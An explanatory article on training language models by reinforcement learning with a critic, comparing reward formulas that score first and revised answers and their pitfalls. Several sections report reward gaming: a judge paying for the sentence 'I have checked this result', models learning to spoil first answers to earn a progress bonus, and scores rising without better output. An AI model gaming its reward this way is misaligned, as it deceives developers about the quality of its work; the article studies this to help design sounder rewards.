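# Changing the reward while a language model learns from a critic

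## How a language model is trained with a critic, and what can change in its reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, and then to imitate good answers to prompts. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and an evaluator gives each one a score, called the reward. The training procedure then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as a loop of generation, assessment and training.

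A score carries little information. For example, a 0 on a maths problem shows that the answer failed, but not where. Some developers therefore add a second language model, the critic, which writes criticism of an answer so that the first model can revise it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that criticism given while a model is in use improves one answer without changing the model, whereas criticism in training changes the model's parameters and so affects every later answer.

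### One training step

In a small invented problem, a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises the new price by 20%, and the question is how the final price compares with the original. The final price is 4% lower, because 100 falls to 80 and 80 rises to 96. The step below follows the method in *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), scaled down to a handful of answers.

The model writes three first answers. In two of them, the price is unchanged, and in the third it is 4% higher. A checking program compares each result with the known solution and gives all three a score of 0. The critic writes a comment on each answer, for instance that the 20% rise applies to 80, not 100. For each one, the model receives the problem, its first answer and the comment, and writes a revised answer. If one of the three revised answers reaches "4% lower" and scores 1, the procedure groups it with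 the three first answers and updates the model from all four.

Zhang and colleagues ask for revisions only when every first answer has failed, which saves computation. They add only some of the revised answers to the group, choosing correct ones first, because revised answers can differ considerably from what the model writes unaided, and too many of them can disrupt training.

The wording of the criticism matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained by reinforcement learning on scores alone, on the roughly 29% of training questions that it still failed in all four attempts. When they told the model only that its answer was wrong, it corrected itself on 7.05% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.88%). Step-by-step criticism led to a correct revision on 55.37%, even though only about 60% of those critiques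 were valid. The gain therefore seems to have come from the explanation of the error rather than from seeing the correct answer. This may not hold for every critic. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), which rewards a critic for the final results of the model it advises, warns that on short, single-step tasks the critic's best strategy may be to solve the problem and tell the model to copy the solution.

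### From scores to an update

The procedure now has to turn four scores into a change in the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. It computes for each answer an advantage, meaning how much better the answer scored than expected, and takes the group's average as the expectation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

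Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, r̄ is the average score in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around that average. For the scores 0, 0, 0 and 1:

- r̄ = 1/4 = 0.25
- σ = √[(3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433
- each wrong first answer: A = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58
- the correct revised answer: A = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

The update makes the tokens of the revised answer more likely and those of the first answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If the group had contained only the three first answers, every score would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

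Details vary between methods. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are equal. Zhang and colleagues don't divide by σ because they hold that doing so biases the update; their advantages for the same four answers would be −0.25 and +0.75. Their update also treats the revised answer as a response to the question alone, so the model learns to produce it without seeing the criticism. Other methods keep the criticism in the training text. The model can then learn to turn a comment into a correction, but Tayal and colleagues note that it may also learn to follow wrong comments.

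Clipping and a KL penalty both limit how far the model moves. Clipping removes the incentive to shift a token's probability beyond a set range in one update. The KL penalty (named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. GRPO multiplies this penalty by a coefficient β and subtracts it from the quantity training maximises. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, with 64 answers to each question, and describes the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a learned evaluator. But Zhang and colleagues remove the penalty so that the model can move far towards the revised answers, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration.

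### Critic, value function and judge

In most writing on reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the method from which GRPO descends, trains a value function alongside the model, and Besta and colleagues call this value function the critic. At each token of an unfinished answer, it estimates the expected reward by the end of the answer, and PPO uses the estimate as the baseline for its advantages. The value function outputs numbers, which the model never reads. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline and needs no value function, so the literature calls it "critic-free". The label applies even to a run in which another language model comments on the answers at every step.

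The training judge is the evaluator whose score the model learns to raise. For the price problem, it is a program that compares two numbers. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, it may be a language model that applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. In both cases the score is a proxy for the true goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers use proxies because people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because a property such as truthfulness has no simple algorithmic definition. Even the program's score is a proxy, since the developers want a model that reasons correctly about percentages, and a lucky guess of "4% lower" also scores 1.

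Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the training score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the true reward must fall while the proxy (the training score) rises. The wider definition also covers runs in which the score rises but quality doesn't, which developers would want to know about because they waste computation. The same paper cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy can be hacked unless it or the true reward is constant. Another exception is a proxy that ranks all possible behaviour exactly as the true goal does, but no practical judge comes close to that. Even when a proxy can be hacked, a given training run may never find the exploit.

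To detect gaming, researchers need a second set of scores to compare with the training judge's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the same answers with the training judge and with a panel of three stronger models that is not used in training. The paper treats the panel as a better reference, but not as the truth. The judge and the panel apply the same rubric, so comparing their scores can reveal when the judge misapplies the criteria, but not when the criteria reward the wrong thing.

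### Why a fixed reward can stop teaching

The simplest reason is that scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give four advantages of 0, just as four failures do. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a group of answers reward-saturated when every answer in it receives the same maximum score. To test how much a model could still learn from such data with plain GRPO, they trained two small Qwen3 models only on maths problems that the untrained model had solved in eight attempts out of eight. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.15 to 28.93 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.76 to 38.74 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The second gain is respectable, perhaps because a model that solves a problem eight times can still fail on a later attempt, and one failure in a group of successes makes the advantages nonzero.

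Some training programs discard groups whose answers all score the same. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer. This avoids some useless updates, but leaves fewer usable problems as the model improves. Performance can also level off while many problems remain unsolved. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it levelled off after 120 steps, and using eight times as many training prompts brought no significant gain, yet the model kept failing the 29% of questions on which the critic later helped.

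The model's errors also change during training. Early on, it may calculate both percentages from the same starting price, and a critic that is good at spotting that mistake is useful. Later, the model avoids this mistake but makes errors in longer chains of calculation, where the old comments no longer apply. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore alternates between updating the critic and the model, so that the model can act on the criticism and still improve from it.

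A learned evaluator can also become outdated as the model trains. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed learned evaluator with one that its developers recalibrated during the run. At successive checkpoints, the developers carried out four proposals from the model in each of 60 held-out cases and compared the real results with the predicted rewards. The fixed evaluator was about as reliable as the recalibrated one at first but became less reliable as the model changed. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO in 2024, had anticipated this problem. It includes a variant of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on the newest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in.

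The model can also learn to exploit loopholes in the reward. Suppose a rubric gives a point for checking the result, and the judge awards it to any answer containing the sentence "I have checked this result". Once the model happens to write that sentence, the answer gets a positive advantage and the sentence becomes more common, whether or not the model checks anything. If the judge never changes, the loophole remains until the run ends.

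### What a developer can revise

Keeping the reward fixed can still be reasonable. Besta and colleagues note that a frozen reward model gives training a stationary objective, which a developer loses by changing the reward.

The smallest change a developer can make is to adjust the weights on parts of the reward. The developer might start with half the points for the correct result and half for clearly stated steps, then shift weight to the result once the steps are reliably clear. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a method for locating findings in medical images, ties such a schedule to the model's performance. A larger change is to rewrite the criteria, for instance by adding a line that requires an actual second calculation instead of the sentence about checking. The developer can also retrain or replace the evaluator, which may then give the same answer a different score under the same rubric.

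Withdrawing the critic's help can make the task harder without changing the reward rule. If the critic comments on every failed answer in the first half of a run and on none in the second, scores will probably drop, but the checking program still gives 1 for "4% lower" and 0 for anything else.

The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026) sorts adaptive methods into four classes by what they do to the task reward, the score that defines the original objective. It presents these classes as its own analytical device, not as standard terms. They apply to training with a critic roughly as follows.

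| Treatment of the task reward | Example in the review | Possible counterpart with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Add to it | A bonus for novelty that shrinks as situations become familiar | A progress bonus (extra reward for improving on the first answer) whose size changes during the run |
| Replace it | A reward model that developers retrain during the run | A retrained judge or rewritten rubric as the only source of the score |
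| Redistribute or relabel it | Spreading one final score over the tokens of an answer | Dividing one final score between the first and the revised answer |
| Leave it alone | Changing the choice of tasks or the computation of the update | Withdrawing the critic's comments |

The available guarantees depend on whether a change adds to the task reward or replaces the objective. Mathematical results on when an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged apply directly only to methods that add to a task reward. A rubric-based run often has no separate task reward, so new criteria or a new judge replace the objective, and any claim that the goal is still the same needs its own argument or an outside check. Changing weights can do either. A developer who varies an extra reward for clarity while keeping the reward for correctness constant is adding to the task reward, but shifting weights among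 the criteria of a rubric that makes up the whole reward changes the objective.

### Changing scores under an unchanging rule

A reward can change during training even when the rule that computes it stays the same. Suppose the reward is r2 + 0.5 × (r2 − r1), where r1 and r2 are the scores of the first and revised answers. Early in training, a typical pair of scores might be 0.2 and 0.6, so the second term adds a bonus of 0.2. Later the pair might be 0.7 and 0.8, and the bonus falls to 0.05. Bahrpeyma's review calls a reward rule dynamic if someone or something revises its parameters after training has begun, and static if a fixed rule only receives new inputs. The rule in this example is static, but changing its multiplier from 0.5 to 0.2 at step 500 would make it dynamic. The review also counts a gradual reduction on a timetable as dynamic, because it treats training progress as one kind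 of information that can drive a change.

Advantages are misleading in the same way. In the price problem, the one correct answer out of four had an advantage of 1.73. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, even though the checking program would still have given it a score of 1.

### Two questions for the designer

Bahrpeyma organises the theory around two questions a designer can ask about any proposed change to the reward. The first is whether the change makes learning easier, and the second is whether the behaviour it favours is still the best under the original goal. The second question has established theoretical answers, at least for certain constructions. There is much less theory on the first, so a designer has to run experiments to answer it.

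Yang and colleagues tested modified rewards that stayed the same throughout each run. On their saturated problems, they added a score from a pretrained reward model to the correctness score, and the benchmark averages rose to 29.62 and 40.24, above plain GRPO for both models. When they instead rewarded solutions that differed from the others in the group, the averages were 27.97 and 35.11, slightly below those of the untrained models. They also added imaginary zero scores to each saturated group, which gives every correct answer a positive advantage but adds no information about the answers. With three zeros, the smaller model improved to 30.70, but the larger one reached only 35.87, compared with 38.74 under plain GRPO. Restoring differences in advantage is evidently not enough unless they reflect differences in the quality of the answers.

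## Scoring an answer before and after criticism

When a model answers, reads criticism and revises, the training judge can score both the first answer (r1) and the revised one (r2). The designer then has to decide how to turn the two scores into a reward. This is difficult because the same model writes both answers, so a larger gap between r1 and r2 can come from a better revision or a worse first answer.

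The simplest choice is to score only the revised answer (r2). The designer can also add the first answer's score to it (r1 + r2), reward only the gain (r2 − r1), or add a progress bonus to the sum (r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1)). All four rewards train the model that answers. If the critic is also being trained, it needs its own reward.

### Three models under four rewards

Suppose three models answer the same problems. Model A's average score is 0.6 both before and after criticism. Model B's rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Model C's rises from 0.1 to 0.7, because it writes bad first answers and then repairs them.

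| Reward | A (0.6, 0.6) | B (0.6, 0.7) | C (0.1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| r1 + r2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| r2 − r1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| r1 + r2 + 0.5(r2 − r1) | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| r1 + r2 + 10(r2 − r1) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |

Most users would want model B, which scores as high as C after criticism and far higher without it. Only the plain sum and the sum with a small bonus rank B first. Scoring the revised answer alone leaves B and C tied, and the other two rewards score C well above B.

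Collecting the terms shows why the size of the bonus matters:

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2

Below α = 1, a better first answer raises the reward. At α = 1, the first answer no longer affects the reward directly, and the reward is 2 × r2. Above α = 1, r1 has a negative weight, so the model can raise its reward by making the first answer worse, as long as r2 falls by less than (α − 1)/(α + 1) times the fall in r1. At α = 10 that fraction is 9/11, so a model that cut r1 by 0.5 would gain reward unless r2 fell by more than about 0.41.

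The four choices therefore lie on one scale. The plain sum is α = 0, the revised answer alone is α = 1, and as α grows the reward approaches a multiple of the gain. The reason for choosing a value above 1 is a failure that researchers encountered when they rewarded only the final result.

### The collapse behind SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe, which uses no critic. After its first answer, the model receives a fixed instruction that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds. A checking program scores each answer 1 or 0. The experiments are therefore more informative about the reward than about how a model learns from detailed comments.

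Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's first answers were correct on 52.6% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and its revised answers were correct on 41.4%. Revision changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6% of the problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the revised answer's score, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. They call this "behaviour collapse". On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward r2 either by learning to correct itself or by learning to write the best possible first answer and repeat it. Once the model mostly repeats itself, it produces few corrections for training to reinforce.

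SCoRe is meant to prevent this by training in two stages. In the first, only the revised answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the starting model. The model then has little room to raise its reward by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to change them. In the second stage, each answer earns its own score, and the revised answer also earns a bonus of α(r2 − r1), where r1 and r2 are the scores of the first and revised answers and α = 10. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the bonus is +10 for correcting a wrong answer, −10 for abandoning a right one and 0 otherwise. The reward changes once during training, on a fixed schedule, and α stays constant within the second stage.

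After training, the model solved 60.0% of the MATH problems with its first answer and 64.4% with its revised one. Revision had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, which is the 15.6-point improvement that Kumar and colleagues quote in their abstract. Most of it (14.4 points) came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong ones. However, the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct, and the share it corrected rose from under 10% to 14.5%. Correction improved more in programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, Gemini 1.0 Pro went from correcting 7.9% of the problems to correcting 15.2%, and the accuracy of its revised answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

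The bonus accounts for a modest part of the result. Without it, the same two-stage training reached 62.6% on revised MATH answers instead of 64.4%, a difference of nine problems out of 500. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy more, by 3.0 points.

### Whether the bonus reaches the first answer

With α = 10, the total weight on r1 is −9, yet SCoRe did not produce something like model C. First-answer accuracy on MATH was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. On HumanEval, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4% during training, a difference of two problems out of 164.

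The main reason is that SCoRe doesn't credit the first answer with the reward for the revised one. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor sets how much a later reward counts towards earlier actions. Kumar and colleagues set it to 0, so the update reinforces the first answer according to r1 alone and the revised answer according to r2 + 10(r2 − r1). The −10 × r1 in the second reward therefore never counts directly against a good first answer.

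That term has little effect on the revised answer either. The first answer is already fixed when the model writes its revision, so −10 × r1 is the same whatever the model writes next. In standard policy gradient methods (the family of update rules that SCoRe uses), such a constant adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update. The remaining term is 11 × r2, so on average the bonus makes the revised answer's score count 11 times as much, relative to the first answer's score and the KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as rewarding progress, and for a single pair of answers it does, but much of its effect could come from this heavier weight.

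The first answer's own reward, r1, also helps protect it, as does the KL penalty, which is strong in the first stage and light in the second. Training on one answer can still change the other, because the same parameters produce both. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart. In one phase they updated it only on its revised answers, and its first answers improved as well. That side effect was welcome, but it may not be in other cases.

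Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with α = 1, and the model again stopped correcting itself. This did not test whether a large bonus leads the model to worsen its first answers. Under those settings, the first answer's tokens earn r1 + 0.8(2r2 − r1) = 0.2r1 + 1.6r2, so a better first answer still increases the reward. With α = 10, they would earn −7r1 + 8.8r2, so a better first answer would lower the reward for a given r2. Copying SCoRe's bonus into a system that gives both answers one shared reward would create an incentive to worsen the first answer, which SCoRe's way of assigning credit avoids.

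### One shared reward for both answers

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, did use a shared reward, and first answers did get worse under one setting. They trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write and revise Python programs, again without outside comments. An answer's score is the proportion of tests that the program passes, and the reward for the pair is

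(r2 − r1) + γr1

where γ sets how much of the first answer's score the reward gives back. At γ = 0 this is the gain alone, at γ = 1 it is r2 alone, and at γ = 2 it is the plain sum, so the experiments with γ compare three of the four choices directly.

Cho and colleagues tried γ = 0, 1 and 2, and none worked well. At γ = 0, training often lowered r1. A bad first answer followed by a decent revision scores higher than two decent answers, and because the reward is shared, the update makes the bad first answer more likely too. Cho and colleagues describe the behaviour as deliberate, but this mechanism can produce it without any intention. At γ = 1, the two answers became closely tied, much as in the collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw, and the model did not learn to correct itself. At γ = 2, training became unstable, and Cho and colleagues suggest that it was unclear which answer had earned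 the reward. They settled on γ = 0.5.

With that setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.0% of the test problems in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, with its first answer and 54.2% with its revised one. Revision corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of the problems and made correct answers wrong on 1.8%. The starting scores were 9.0% and 10.2%, but comparing against them exaggerates the improvement. Before a preparatory round of fine-tuning, the same model had reached 43.8% when its prompt contained three worked examples, so much of the rise in first-answer accuracy may have restored an ability it already had. The 9.2-point gain between answers is better evidence of improvement. Scoring by the proportion of tests passed contributed to that gain, since an all-or-nothing score gave the same first-answer accuracy but only 51.2% after revision.

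Choosing a model by its gain, r2 − r1, can mean choosing the worse one, as a comparison in the same study shows. Cho and colleagues also trained models with a fixed set of first answers, so that only the revision was under training. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B trained this way gained 19.0 points, from 36.4% to 55.4%. Trained by the method with γ = 0.5, it gained only 12.2 points but scored higher both before and after revision, going from 48.2% to 60.4%.

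When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's strong KL penalty on first answers to their small models, the penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They think this happened because small models barely revise, so restricting the first answer also restricts the revised one. Among Qwen's wrong revised answers, 93% were nearly identical to the first answer, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. As a check, they fine-tuned Qwen to write two clearly different answers, and training with the penalty then stayed stable. Training the small Llama model collapsed even without the penalty, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the all-or-nothing score.

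### Why training may miss the exploit

Setting γ = 0.5 reduces the reward for spoiling the first answer but doesn't remove it. The formula simplifies to r2 − 0.5r1, which gives 0.3 for model A, 0.4 for model B and 0.65 for model C. Model C scores higher than B at any γ below 1. Setting γ = 0.5 ranks models in exactly the same order as the sum plus a bonus with α = 3. Even so, first answers mostly improved in the experiments with γ = 0.5.

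One likely reason is how training starts. If a small model repeats its first answer after criticism, r1 = r2 and its reward is γ times that score. At γ = 0.5, a better repeated answer earns a higher reward, so early training improves the first answer. At γ = 0, the reward depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a repeated answer earns zero however good it is.

Making the first answer worse can also make the revision worse, because copying a good program is easier than repairing a bad one. At γ = 0.5, a model that lowers r1 by 0.5 gains 0.25 in reward, so it loses overall if r2 falls by more than 0.25. At γ = 0, it still gains overall until r2 has fallen by 0.5. The KL penalty also discourages large changes, though it evidently did not prevent the decline at γ = 0.

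These obstacles could weaken during a run. A model that learns to write a correct program from scratch on its second try no longer needs a good first answer, so it loses less reward by spoiling the first one. A reward that was safe at the start may therefore become exploitable. A sensible precaution is to record r1 separately throughout training and compare it with the accuracy of a model trained to answer only once. The total reward and the gain both rise as a model moves from B to C, so they can't be used to detect this problem.

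### Several revisions of one first answer

In Tang and colleagues' training setup, the choice among the four rewards makes no difference. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes code for a chart and then sees the resulting picture, or an error message if the code failed. In the first phase of reinforcement learning, the model writes one first answer per chart and then eight separate revisions of it. GRPO compares the eight revisions with each other and trains the model only on them.

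Because all eight revisions share the same r1, adding or subtracting any multiple of it shifts every score equally, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the group average. If r1 is 0.6 and three of the revisions score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, subtracting 0.6 from each leaves the differences between them unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the factor 1 + α. All four rewards therefore produce identical advantages, and the model gains nothing by writing a worse first answer. It still encounters its current mistakes, since it writes new first answers as training proceeds.

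In the second phase, the model writes both answers afresh each time, and the update covers both. Tang and colleagues considered adding a share of r1 and a fixed bonus whenever r2 exceeded r1, but got their best results by scoring only the final answer. Rewarding r2 led to collapse in the other studies, but this model had already practised revising during the first phase and received real information about its errors. SCoRe's first stage also rewards r2 alone, while holding the first answer in place. Scoring only the revised answer seems risky mainly when the model does not yet know how to revise and can freely improve its first answer instead.

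The chart experiments also show that a model can raise its score without making its charts more accurate. Before this training, an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved its average score by 1.5% between answers by fixing programs that had crashed. The proportion of programs that ran rose by 10.7%, but among charts that rendered both times, the score fell by 1.03%.

### Rewarding the four outcomes separately

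When each answer is either right or wrong, a pair of answers from before and after criticism has four possible outcomes. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set a separate reward for each outcome. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on science questions. After its first answer, the model receives a comment that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses support. The comment has a random tone and contains no hint of the solution, so the model cannot succeed by always changing its answer after criticism.

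| Outcome | r2 | r1 + r2 | r2 − r1 | (r2 − r1) + 0.5r1 | ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Right kept | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Wrong kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Scoring r2 alone gives a corrected answer the same score as one that was right both times, and an abandoned right answer the same score as one that was wrong both times. The gain gives the same score for keeping a right answer as for keeping a wrong one. ReCrit scores all four cases differently. It also makes the benefit of a right revision depend on the first answer, which no weighted sum of r1 and r2 can do. In each of the other columns, a right revision scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. Under ReCrit, it scores 1.1 more after a wrong first answer and 1.6 more after a right one, so the reward puts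 extra weight on keeping right answers.

The small penalty for staying wrong needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of questions the model corrected from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones, presumably because the penalty encouraged it to change answers without good reason.

The reward is larger for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one, which would encourage wrong first answers if it were also applied to them. Xu and colleagues assign the credit mainly to the revised answer. Average first-answer accuracy rose slightly for the 9-billion-parameter model but fell from about 39.2% to 37.9% for the smaller one. That drop is weak evidence that the reward encouraged wrong first answers, but a designer would want to monitor it.

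Xu and colleagues added the parts of the method to the larger model one at a time to find out which ones helped. The figures are percentages of questions, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Training | First answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Revised answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.29 | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Final-answer reward | 44.86 | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Reward by outcome | 45.91 | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
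| Plus tuned weights | 46.14 | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| Plus more credit to the revision | 46.57 | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| Plus a separate finalising model | 46.63 | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

The final-answer reward made the model correct more wrong answers but also abandon more right ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Rewarding by outcome raised corrections without a matching rise in losses. The last row adds a second language model of the same size, which reads the question and the candidate answers and chooses one, so it should not count as an effect of the reward. The headline result of 55.59% includes this model, so the fairer comparison is 53.00% against 45.03%.

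Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a wider spread of scores within each group. Suppose four revised answers are all right, two of them corrections and two of them right answers kept. Scoring r2 alone gives four advantages of 0, so the update has no signal. ReCrit's scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, which provide a signal but make the two kept answers less likely even though they are right. Some of the extra spread therefore reflects whether the model's first answer happened to be right. Such effects may largely average out over many groups, and the ablation suggests they did no great harm, but a wider spread of scores is a poor reason on its own to prefer a reward.

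### When the criticism argues for a wrong answer

ReCrit's comments contain no arguments, but a real critic may argue at length for a specific wrong answer. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train for this case by having the model write the strongest objection it can to its own answer, judge whether the objection's answer is right, and then give a revised answer.

Abbasloo and Cheng's reward gives 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right revised answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It subtracts 0.5 if the model abandons a right answer, and 0.5 if it starts wrong, meets a right objection and still ends wrong. A right revision earns 2 points instead of 1 when both the first answer and the objection were wrong. They acknowledge that rewarding the correction of a flawed first answer creates an obvious exploit, but their weights limit it well. The highest-scoring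 correction earns 2.4 points, the same as two right answers and a correct ruling, so a model can at most break even by deliberately getting its first answer wrong.

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B for comparison. When each model responded to its own objections on nine benchmarks, SCoRe raised Qwen's accuracy after the objection from 50.0% to 53.2%. The advantage disappeared when every model received the same first answers and the same objections, written by Gemini-3.8-flash. Qwen scored 52.3% before training, 51.6% after SCoRe and 66.4% after their method. SCoRe had improved the model's first answers but not its judgement of objections. This is unsurprising, since SCoRe trains on a fixed instruction that contains no argument, and the test resembles the training in Abbasloo and Cheng's method much more closely.

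Abbasloo and Cheng asked Qwen 327 questions, with objections from 17 sources. When the model was right and the objection wrong, their training raised the proportion of correct final answers from 53.3% to 88.9%. But when the objection was right and the model wrong, the proportion fell from 84.1% to 53.3%, even though the reward penalised both kinds of mistake equally.

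## Checking whether the added reward changes the goal

A developer usually adds a progress bonus to help the model learn to revise, without meaning to change its goal. But if the bonus is large enough, a model that writes bad first answers and repairs them earns more reward than one that answers well both times. The progress bonus fails a mathematical test for this kind of problem, which reinforcement learning researchers had long before anyone trained language models this way.

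The standard example is a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent (a program that learns by acting) to ride a bicycle towards a goal. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts that they added a reward that seemed reasonable, and the agent learned to ride in a loop to collect it repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar risk in football, where an agent rewarded for touching the ball might keep touching and releasing it instead of trying to win.

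### Added rewards that cancel

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of added reward cannot cause this failure. The designer gives every state (the situation in which the agent acts) a number Φ, called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns the added reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, not the weight for which Cho and colleagues used the same letter. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that passes through four states earns

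(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

When the added rewards are summed, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the bicycle rides a loop through potentials of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, the added rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. If it were rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away, it would gain 2 on every lap.

With discounting, the sum over T steps is

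Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), for t from 0 to T − 1

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the added reward changes the total by the same amount however the agent behaves, and the best behaviour doesn't change. The same holds in every later state s, where the long-run value of every action falls by the same amount, Φ(s).

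In a task that ends, the first term doesn't vanish. The potential of the final state must then not depend on what the agent did, and designers usually set it to zero. This condition applies to language models because every answer they write ends.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, no other added reward based on moves between states is guaranteed to be safe. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that other forms can still be safe in particular cases. A reward that fails the test therefore has no general guarantee of safety, and the designer has to work out what it does in the task at hand.

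### Potentials that change over time

The 1999 theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change as the agent acts:

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The formula uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches. When the agent leaves that second state on the next step, the formula subtracts the number it just added. The potentials therefore still cancel in the sum, however much they change.

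Under Bahrpeyma's conditions, the task reward and the environment's responses must stay the same, and each potential must be known when the agent makes the corresponding decision. In a task that ends, the final potential again must not depend on the last action.

### The test applied to two answers

An episode with a first answer, a critic's comment and a revised answer has three states: the prompt alone, the prompt with the first answer and the comment, and the finished episode. Because the middle state contains the first answer, that answer's score, r1, can be used as the state's potential. The table shows what different potentials add to the reward, without discounting.

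| Added reward | For the first answer | For the revised answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentials 0, αr1, 0 | +αr1 | −αr1 | 0 |
| Progress bonus | 0 | α(r2 − r1) | α(r2 − r1) |
| Potentials 0, αr1, αr2 | +αr1 | α(r2 − r1) | αr2 |

The first choice meets the conditions, and its two parts cancel for every possible pair of answers. The progress bonus resembles a difference of potentials but differs from one in two ways. It subtracts αr1 from the revised answer's reward without first adding αr1 to the first answer's reward, and it gives the final state a potential of αr2, which depends on the model's last answer.

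Adding the missing αr1 to the reward for the first answer fixes only the first fault, as the last row shows. If the original goal is r1 + r2, the reward becomes r1 + (1 + α)r2. Under the original goal, a model that scores 0.8 on both answers beats one that scores 0.5 on the first and 0.9 on the second, by 1.6 to 1.4. With α = 10, the second model gets the higher reward, 10.4 to 9.6.

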